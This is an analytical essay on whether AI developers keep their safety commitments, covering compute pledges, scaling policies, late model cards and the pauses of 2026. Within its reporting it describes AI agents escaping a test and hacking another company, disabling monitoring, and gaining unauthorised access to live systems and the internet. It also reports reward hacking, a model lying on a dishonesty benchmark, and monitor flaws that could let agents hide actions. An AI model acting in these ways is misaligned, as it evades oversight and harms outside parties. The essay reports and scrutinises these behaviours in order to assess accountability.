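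A bigger limitation for the question of neglect is that the reviewers used their own safety standards to grade companies, not what each company had promised. A developer that promised nothing could receive the same F as one that broke a promise. The reviewers came closer to comparing promises with conduct on whistleblowing, where they judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their written policies. Meta's written policy was reasonable, for example, but the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

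### Frameworks and reports with a due date

Checking whether a company has published a document is easier than checking whether it has behaved well. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments were to release details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. That November, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not published a framework.

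METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives the same total. It shows six companies with no framework, plus IBM and Samsung, whose published documents on related topics did not cover severe risks from advanced models. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), both signatories, still had no framework.

Writing a framework costs very little compared with training a model, so expense alone does not explain why eight companies missed the deadline. Some of the eight do not build the most capable models and may have seen little need for a framework. Others may have wanted to avoid publishing a threshold that could later delay a release. The Seoul commitments also include a harder promise, not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company cannot keep its risks below the thresholds, and a list of published frameworks can't show whether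 companies would keep that promise.

Developers have also been late with safety reports on individual models, often called model cards or system cards. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). It published a technical report some weeks later, which critics called short on detail, according to *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues*. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, and a spokesperson explained that it was "not a frontier model".

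That explanation may be correct under the terms OpenAI had accepted. The July 2023 version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. Google has less of an excuse under the same terms, because it advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as leading common benchmarks by a wide margin. Two releases are too few to show how often reports are late. Measuring that would require the dates of every release and report, and a rule for which models count. A developer that applied the rule itself could improve its record by deciding that fewer of its models count.

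A report published on time can also describe tests that were done late. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its external testing related to internal use of a model. It said outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

### Duties set by law

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish such a report before or when it offers outsiders a new or substantially modified frontier model. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* explains that large developers must include the results of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their safety framework. A report as late as Google's would be unlawful if the law covered the model, and it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

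Developers that already publish this information in system cards automatically comply with the California law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that the law makes companies disclose what they intend to do, but that controlling catastrophic risk requires proof of what they do. A regulator could easily show that a report was missing, but would find it much harder to show that a published report relied on careless tests.

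In the European Union, similar information about models goes to regulators and not to the public, so outsiders can't score it. But developers must publish a summary of their training data, and enforcement of that duty began on 2 August 2026. Five days later, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries found and 20 more believed to be missing, about a third of the total. It mostly graded the summaries C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness.

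These summaries concern data, not safety, and some of the 20 may not have been due. For example, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it might not need a second one if Sol is based on Luna. The quality of the summaries is more informative than the number missing, because the official template has a question about which websites a developer collected data from, and no developer listed them. Companies left out details that copyright holders could have used against them, even though they had a legal duty and a precise form to fill in.

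### Hidden compliance, existing habits and pay

Companies may keep some commitments without publishing the evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a full account of how a company protects its model weights could help a thief, so part of the low score for weight security may reflect sensible secrecy. Semafor reports that Google DeepMind raised a similar objection to ratings by SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses developers' written safety plans, saying the ratings left out some of its safety work. DeepMind had scored twice as high as Meta in October 2024, but Meta had overtaken it by the next round. Meta may have become safer or only written a better plan.

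Some evidence suggests that secrecy does not explain most of the low scores. In 2024 a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments what they had done, which gave them a chance to describe unpublished work. Six replied, though their answers were brief and nobody checked them. Wang and colleagues say their findings largely agree with hers, including on weak progress in sharing information and rewarding outside reports of flaws.

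A lawsuit can uncover internal records that scorers never see. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked another company. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The claims are untested, but they concern the company with the highest score in the White House study. Bonta also relies on OpenAI's own report that its agents were able to disable monitoring. Developers might conclude that publishing less is safer for them, though it would lose them points on a scorecard.

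A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed what a company did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group already worked in ways that suited the commitments. One of their searches covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn a point for something it did months before it signed. Compliance with the new laws will be hard to interpret for the same reason, because CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026, found that the American state measures that passed were modest and mirrored what the industry already did.

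The scores also can't show whether pay matters, because pay links hardly vary between the companies. Microsoft is a partial exception because it has a security bonus for executives. It scored 67 percent on protecting model weights, the commitment closest to what the bonus rewards, but so did OpenAI and Anthropic, which have not disclosed such a bonus. Microsoft's bonus was only six months old at the cut-off, so even a much higher score would not have shown that it worked. A better test would compare the change in Microsoft's score after the bonus began with the change at its rivals over the same period, but Wang and colleagues scored each company only once.

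## Cases in which an AI developer's safety commitment gave way

Scorecards show whether a company has published evidence of keeping a promise. To judge why a promise gave way, readers also need to know what the company would have had to give up to keep it, and who decided not to. The four commitments described here were noticed because they gave way or appeared to, so they can't show how often this happens. But they differ in how precise they were and in how much a developer would have had to give up to keep them, which helps to distinguish between the possible explanations.

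### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. OpenAI could otherwise use that computing power to train new products or serve customers.

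OpenAI disbanded the team the following May, after both leaders resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reviewed computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between reviews, but these sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI answered Kahn's requests for comment.

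The pledge specified 20 percent but not how to calculate it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. Over four years, 20 percent a year would give the team 80 units, while 5 percent a year would give it 20. If OpenAI could leave most of the work until the fourth year, nobody could prove a breach until July 2027, three years after it closed the team.

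OpenAI and its critics also disagreed about who should receive the computing power. In 2024, U.S. senators wrote to OpenAI asking how it would dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research or, if it would not, what percentage it was dedicating. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports that OpenAI promised in reply to uphold the commitment "over multiple years", so it did not have to answer the question about the percentage. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then posted that the 20 percent was for safety efforts "across the entire company", according to NDTV.

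In its original announcement, OpenAI expected "many teams" to contribute, which partly supports Altman. But it dedicated the computing power to controlling superintelligent systems, and it described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI counted product safety towards the 20 percent, the pledge would be much easier to meet.

In an April 2026 *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it estimated that it received between 1 and 2 percent of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest chips. The team's researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the article at length in *OpenAI #16*.

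The 2 percent estimate is a share of OpenAI's total at the time, while the pledge was a share of what it had secured by July 2023. If the total had doubled from 100 to 200 units a year, 2 percent would be 4 units. That is far below 20 units a year but only slightly below the 5 required by the most lenient version of the pledge, so the estimate doesn't prove that OpenAI broke that version. It does suggest that the team OpenAI had called its "chief basic research bet" received much less than most readers would have expected.

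Farrow and Marantz valued the promised computing power at potentially more than $1 billion. They report that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike called the effort "a pretty effective retention tool". If both accounts are right, the promise helped OpenAI retain staff who cared about safety, while at least one of the executives deciding on computing requests had never expected the company to fulfill it. Some of the people who made the promise may still have meant it.

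Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its share of computing power. He lost that influence after voting to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Five sources said the team's access got worse after that, while another said the problems had existed from the start. If the five are right, the team's share depended on one person's standing, as might happen when no executive is responsible for meeting a target and no budget is set aside for it.

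Missing terms and high cost are the explanations that best fit this case. Difficulty of measurement doesn't fit, because chips are easy to count. OpenAI's public replies did not blame competitors. A yearly schedule and a named executive would have made the shortfall visible within months, but an executive who thought the commitment unrealistic would probably have opposed a schedule too.

OpenAI may instead have revised its commitment in good faith. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described an approach that put more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical research into future ones. That could have justified giving Superalignment fewer resources. But they explained the approach publicly only as the team was closing, and OpenAI said later that year that it still stood by the 20 percent commitment.

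### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's pledge was more detailed. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures could not keep up. The policy therefore had thresholds and a rule that safety took priority over commercial work when the two conflicted.

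In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards, which include filters to block content that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic says its policy gave it an incentive to develop the filters and that the safeguards came at "reasonable costs" to its operations. The company is assessing its own policy, but its account suggests that a developer can get safeguards built without a bonus by making them a condition of launching a model.

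On 24 February 2026, before any of its models had triggered a pause, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0.

| Situation | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons | Third-level safeguards required | Anthropic will keep these safeguards or better ones, whatever its rivals do |
| A model could greatly accelerate AI research | Stricter safeguards required at higher levels, most of them not yet defined | Anthropic plans particular security, monitoring and testing projects, and recommends stronger protection for the whole industry |
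| Required safeguards are not ready | Pause training | No general duty to pause, only duties to delay that depend on rivals' conduct |

Anthropic stopped promising the safety measures it expected to be very expensive, or even impossible, for one company, but kept the safeguards it had already found affordable. It says of all its recommendations for the industry that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One of these is protection against misuse and theft of a model that would work even against people backed by a leading state.

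Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had found thresholds harder to apply than expected, because its models passed most of the quick biology tests but passing didn't prove they were dangerous. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the higher safeguards seemed unachievable without their help. As an example, Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called security against the most capable attackers "currently not possible".

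Anthropic's other reason was that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, though it acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost quotes a statement to Business Insider in which the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

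The old policy had also put pressure on the people judging the models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design it, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a model that crossed certain thresholds could have forced a ruinous slowdown (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). He doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Still, the pressure resembles that on Chinese officials close to their death ceilings. A bonus for never breaching the policy would have increased it, because managers could have earned the bonus by deciding that a model was below the threshold.

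Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year when Gallagher wrote. A three-month pause that cut revenue by only a tenth while it lasted would have cost the company about $500 million. The loss might have been much larger if customers had moved permanently to a rival.

The change only partly meets the standards of an honest revision. Anthropic published its reasons and introduced new duties, such as regular risk reports and outside reviews in some circumstances. However, these duties make risks more visible, whereas the old rule was meant to stop development. In his analysis of version 3.0, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic had already changed requirements somewhat when they became inconvenient. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would easily discard such policies for this reason. Their prediction is more persuasive than a diagnosis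 made afterwards, but it doesn't show whether commercial cost or concern about careless rivals mattered more to Anthropic.

The case counts against the strongest version of the claim, that safety commitments lose to commercial goals only because they lack specific terms. Anthropic's pledge had thresholds and a rule for trade-offs, and it still gave way. The best explanation is competition, which increased what Anthropic could expect to lose by pausing and provided an argument that pausing would do no good. Anthropic's leaders could also rewrite the rule when they no longer wanted to follow it. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy from April and May 2026.

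However, Anthropic had not defined most of the higher safeguards in its pledge, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and nobody's pay depended on keeping the pledge. The third-level safeguards survived, but they were both better defined and cheaper than the higher ones, so it is unclear from this case whether precise wording would have saved an expensive commitment.

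### Google's upgrade to Deep Think

Publishing a safety report on time is a less expensive commitment to keep, so expense is a weaker excuse for publishing late. On 12 February 2026, Google released an upgraded version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. According to Gallagher, it scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

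Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies' safety policies. The group asked Google whether it had published new evaluations. A spokesperson first answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson said Google had run additional evaluations, and that these confirmed the upgrade was safe to launch. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this model, and that users therefore had access to an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited its predecessor's evaluations when questioned.

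The test scores don't prove this. Deep Think uses more computing power for each answer than Gemini 3 Pro, so it could score higher with the same underlying model. Comparing it with the previous version of Deep Think would have been fairer. Google may also have done all the testing it promised but published the results late. The evidence that the report was late is therefore better than the evidence that tests were missing, and both come from a critic's account of Google's replies.

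If Gallagher is right about the model, waiting for the model card would have delayed Google's release by about a week, which is a serious burden only if a week's lead over rivals is valuable. Undefined terms seem to explain the case better than the burden of waiting, because the framework does not define a material increase in performance and Google decides whether one has occurred. OpenAI's defence of its GPT-5.3-Codex release raised a similar problem. It relied on the model's long-range independence, which Gallagher reports OpenAI said it had no robust way to evaluate.

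### A numerical limit at xAI

xAI's limit of 50 percent dishonesty on the MASK benchmark needed much less interpretation. According to Gallagher, the company's February 2025 draft framework consisted largely of placeholders, and the version containing the limit followed in August, six months after the Seoul deadline.

A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its user's behalf, as coding models often do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. That score alone is not evidence of manipulation, although a series of scores so close to the limit would be.

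xAI could have had a reasonable argument for exempting coding models, since a test of answers to ordinary questions may say little about how safely a model writes software. But it would have been more convincing if the company had written the exemption into its framework, instead of relying on it after a model exceeded the limit. As with Google, no outside body had to approve the company's interpretation.

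The company could have kept the limit by retraining or delaying the model, but Gallagher doesn't estimate the cost of either. The case shows that a precise metric offers little protection when the company that set it can decide which products it covers. A lack of authority to enforce the limit explains this better than a lack of metrics.

### What departing staff can know

Much of the evidence about OpenAI comes from people who left. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His statement is good evidence that the team was short of computing power, because as its co-leader he knew which requests the company had refused and which experiments the team could not run. It is weaker evidence about why, because he might not have known about every competing request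 or what other executives discussed without him.

Five of Kahn's sources supported Leike's account, but they may not have been independent of one another. People who work together hear the same complaints, and some of the sources may have learned about refusals from Leike himself. The later *New Yorker* figures might also have come partly from the same people. Accounts from several people with different jobs, such as someone who allocated the chips and someone who asked for them, would be stronger evidence.

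Staff can sometimes explain why a test was shortened, which outsiders usually can't see. According to The Decoder, OpenAI safety-tested its GPT-4o model in a single week in 2024. In a letter to the company, Senator Chuck Grassley cites a *Washington Post* report that the safety team sped through tests designed to prevent catastrophic harm. A tester could know whether managers fixed the launch date before seeing any results. But testers may favour more testing than a launch needs, and product managers may favour less.

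Former employees who speak publicly are not a representative sample. People who think their company neglects safety are more likely to leave, and journalists have more reason to interview them than people who left over something else. OpenAI's former exit agreements, however, discouraged staff from speaking out. Kahn reports that those who signed could lose their shares even for acknowledging that the non-disparagement clause existed. Altman said OpenAI had never used the provision to take back equity, but the threat could still have kept people quiet.

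Suppose ten people leave a safety team and three criticise the company. The other seven might agree but fear losing their shares, or they might think the company is doing well. The number of public critics is therefore a poor measure of how common their view is, but this doesn't make their criticisms any less likely to be true.

Many critics also have ties to competitors. Leike went to Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to submit their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and OpenAI noted in its response that some now worked at Anthropic. One of the twelve told Fortune (2025) that he had more to lose than to gain from taking part. A job at a rival can give someone a motive to criticise a former employer, but staff who care about safety may also move to a rival because they already believe the criticism.

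Musk's case went to trial in 2026. He argued that Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. Witnesses now faced penalties for lying, and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge their accounts. But Musk owns xAI, a competing AI company, and his lawyers chose which former staff to call.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness Team, testified that the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products. Her team studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, until OpenAI dissolved the team in late 2024. Campbell said OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without such work, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Staff could look for other jobs in the company, but she didn't see one that would let her continue the work she wanted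 to do. She did not claim firsthand knowledge of the executives' reasons for closing the team.

Murati's testimony came closer to showing how a safety check can fail. She said in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Her account is unusually valuable because she was the technology chief and took part in the conversation. But she also runs a rival company, and Kahn's sources connected her and other executives with the refusals of computing power.

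If the former technology chief's account is right, OpenAI had a rule that models should go through a review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, falsely claimed that one model was exempt. A more precise metric would not have prevented this, but it would have helped if only the safety board could confirm an exemption. Her testimony does not establish that the model skipped the review, that it was dangerous or that a commercial deadline was the motive. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) also reports her more general complaint that Altman told different people opposite things, which could lead to a skipped review even if nobody planned to save time.

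A board can't enforce a trade-off rule if nobody tells it when the rule applies, and directors depend on managers for much of what they know. Natasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what he told it. In one example from the *New Yorker* article, an employee asked McCauley after a board meeting whether she knew that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review. Altman had not mentioned the release during many hours of briefing.

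At the trial, David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, criticised Altman's alleged release of the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review. But Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume the facts he was commenting on, so his testimony is not evidence that the review was missing.

The jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict does not show that the former staff were wrong about safety, because the judge had told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC News). If OpenAI released its quarterly computing budgets and its record of refused requests, they would be better evidence about the 20 percent pledge than any witness's memory.

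## Cases in which an AI developer accepted a commercial cost for safety

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, held back models and gave up business for safety reasons, although neither company's safety framework ties anyone's pay to these decisions. These cases are the strongest evidence against the claim that developers neglect safety when nobody's pay depends on it. However, most of the details come from the companies themselves, which benefit from looking careful, and outsiders can't check how much money the delays cost.

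| When (2026) | Decision | What came first | Length or size |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic refuses to lift two limits on military use | Limits written earlier, then a government demand | Contract worth up to $200 million |
| April | Anthropic freezes changes to its training tasks and moves engineers to security work | Problems its own staff found | About a month; roughly 150 engineers |
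| April | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from the public | The model's hacking ability | Access for selected organisations only |
| By mid-August | OpenAI pauses some training | An incident in July | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| August | OpenAI slows development of Astra | A threshold set in advance | About three and a half weeks |
| August | Anthropic pauses its riskier training | Incidents disclosed in July | Several weeks |
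| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | An incident that month | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test results | A release planned for October |
| November | Anthropic delays training its next model | A higher internal standard | At least six weeks |

### Pauses after incidents

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of the test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for the results its developers want. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company used the two weeks to secure its research systems and monitor more of what its models were doing. It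 kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it doesn't give a figure. The effect on sales was probably small at first. In The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Sam Altman says OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and the pause would affect later ones.

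The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers, a continuing expense that customers will not pay for, according to an OpenAI spokesperson. The company has not disclosed how much of its work it monitors. If the monitored work used a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would add 2 percent to the total.

The monitoring came with a trade-off rule that gives staff 30 minutes to establish that the system's most serious kind of alert is a false alarm. If they don't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so the burden of proof is on those who want to continue. OpenAI described the rule only after the July incident, so it doesn't explain the two-week pause, but it could make later pauses depend less on an executive's judgement.

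Anthropic also paused some of its work in the summer after incidents. On 30 July the company disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three tests run by outsiders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company then paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier part of its reinforcement learning.

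The halt to evaluations is weak evidence of a commercial sacrifice, because the evaluations are safety tests and stopping them costs revenue only if a release has to wait for the results. The training pause is better evidence, though *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the announcement, describes the pause as smaller than OpenAI's.

Anthropic disclosed its training pause on 31 August, after most of the training had resumed. In mid-August, when the pause was probably under way or had only just ended, Anthropic argued publicly that it did not need to slow down as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web. If it had paused mainly to look careful, it would have had good reason to announce the pause then, because OpenAI was getting credit for slowing down. But Anthropic may also have stayed silent to avoid drawing attention to the incidents.

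OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, which led to repairs that the company might otherwise have missed.

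The second incident came less than a month after OpenAI had restarted its largest run. The August safeguards were therefore incomplete, although this doesn't show that commercial pressure had cut the work short. Outsiders learned of the October restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another safety evaluator, had described weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

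### A threshold set in advance

OpenAI had another reason to slow down in August besides the July incident. On 7 August it said that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. It said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily, so the government does not seem to have ordered the slowdown.

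This is the clearest case of a metric and a trade-off rule working without a link to pay. OpenAI set the threshold before it had a model that might cross it, and some of the restrictions apply only because of the threshold. For example, the company already monitored tool use when training and evaluating its strongest models, but after 7 August it monitored all use of Astra with tools.

The framework's rule about halting development at the Critical level still left OpenAI a lot of discretion. The company continued some training of Astra under tighter controls. It formally designated the model as Critical only on 1 September, when it also announced that the safeguards were good enough for release. Because OpenAI chose when to make the designation, it never had a model that was officially Critical without safeguards it had judged sufficient.

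OpenAI published test results to support Astra's release. In one test based on the July incident, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of runs without production safeguards, while Astra never did. These results are relevant, but OpenAI stated no pass mark for Astra. It also accepted some lasting cost by limiting access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and warning customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

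OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters on 28 September, it did so because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task in internal tests. By that account, OpenAI acted on test results rather than on harm caused by this particular model. However, OpenAI was in the middle of its September pause, and releasing another model prone to exceeding its instructions would have been hard to defend. Such a model is also a worse product, because customers do not want an agent that takes unauthorised actions.

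### Restraint before an incident

Anthropic accepted some costs months before its July disclosures. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. By spring, Anthropic was creating practice tasks for reinforcement learning faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to these tasks for about a month, found problems in more than 10 percent of them, and reused those only after repairing them.

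Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers were away for two months on average, the company gave up about 25 engineer-years of product work.

These measures resemble Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of limiting the competing activity. While engineers can't work on new features, their only reason to rush security work is that meeting the criteria lets them return to those features. Anthropic did not need to tie pay to security work to get this effect.

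The checks on training tasks were easier to bypass. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in training for too long. Anthropic does not say whether the reviewers were rushed, had too many warnings to examine, or made mistakes.

Anthropic had commercial reasons for much of this work. Reward hacking makes a model less useful, and better security protects trade secrets as well as the public. The April measures are therefore good evidence that the company would postpone product work without a public scandal, but weaker evidence that it would do so for a danger that threatened only people outside the company.

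The restricted release of Mythos Preview had more to do with preventing harm to others. In early April Anthropic said it would not release the model publicly because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. It instead gave access to selected companies and other organisations, which could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. According to the model's system card, the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, so the decision rested on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders.

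Restricting the model cost Anthropic sales to ordinary customers, though it also brought publicity and closer ties with large companies. A developer short of computing power loses less by limiting access, because it couldn't have served everyone. By August, the public could use Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against its use for hacking, while selected partners could use Mythos 5, which lacked those safeguards.

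In November, Anthropic made its longest announced delay, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which set out the company's voluntary steps towards the legislation he was proposing. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that the company had raised the standards it had to meet before pretraining began.

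Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay was six weeks or more and that Anthropic was moving over 100 more employees to safety projects. Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead.

The delay is evidence against the view that developers slow down only after visible harm. But outsiders had not seen the original schedule, and most of the delay was still to come when Anthropic announced it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares and campaigning for laws that would slow its competitors. Mowshowitz is cautious about Amodei's broader claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* concludes that the company sometimes does the right thing at a short-term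 cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

### A contract lost over limits on use

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's commitment explicitly prohibited the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which the company considered too unreliable to be safe. In February 2026 the department demanded permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused.

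President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its sales to defence contractors. Anthropic sued and told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year, whereas the contract alone was worth at most about 1 percent of its annual revenue.

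Anthropic kept its limits on use despite government pressure and competition from OpenAI, which soon announced its own agreement with the department. In the same week, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause training. One difference between the two commitments is that the limits were easy to apply, since Anthropic only had to refuse two kinds of work. A pause could also have cost much more than the contract.

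The refusal brought some commercial benefit. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, and many of Anthropic's staff strongly supported the limits. But Amodei could expect to lose the contract and could not have counted on gaining many new customers. There is no known bonus for refusing. The case is hard to explain unless Anthropic's leaders valued the limits for their own sake or feared losing their staff's trust.

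### The chief executives' calls to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei called for AI developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Within nine hours, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, had publicly endorsed the essay (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

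The companies committed to much less on their own than their leaders recommended for the industry. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman pledged to match this. He also said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying a listing can postpone access to money, but it also spares a company the scrutiny of public investors. Musk and Hassabis supported the direction but announced no restrictions on their own companies.

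Berkowitz suggests that political pressure was one motive. Congressional elections were 51 days away, some legislators wanted to force a pause, and the industry may have hoped to avoid harsher rules. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements were a bid to shape regulation in their favour. Amodei argued that American companies should not slow down by more than their lead over China.

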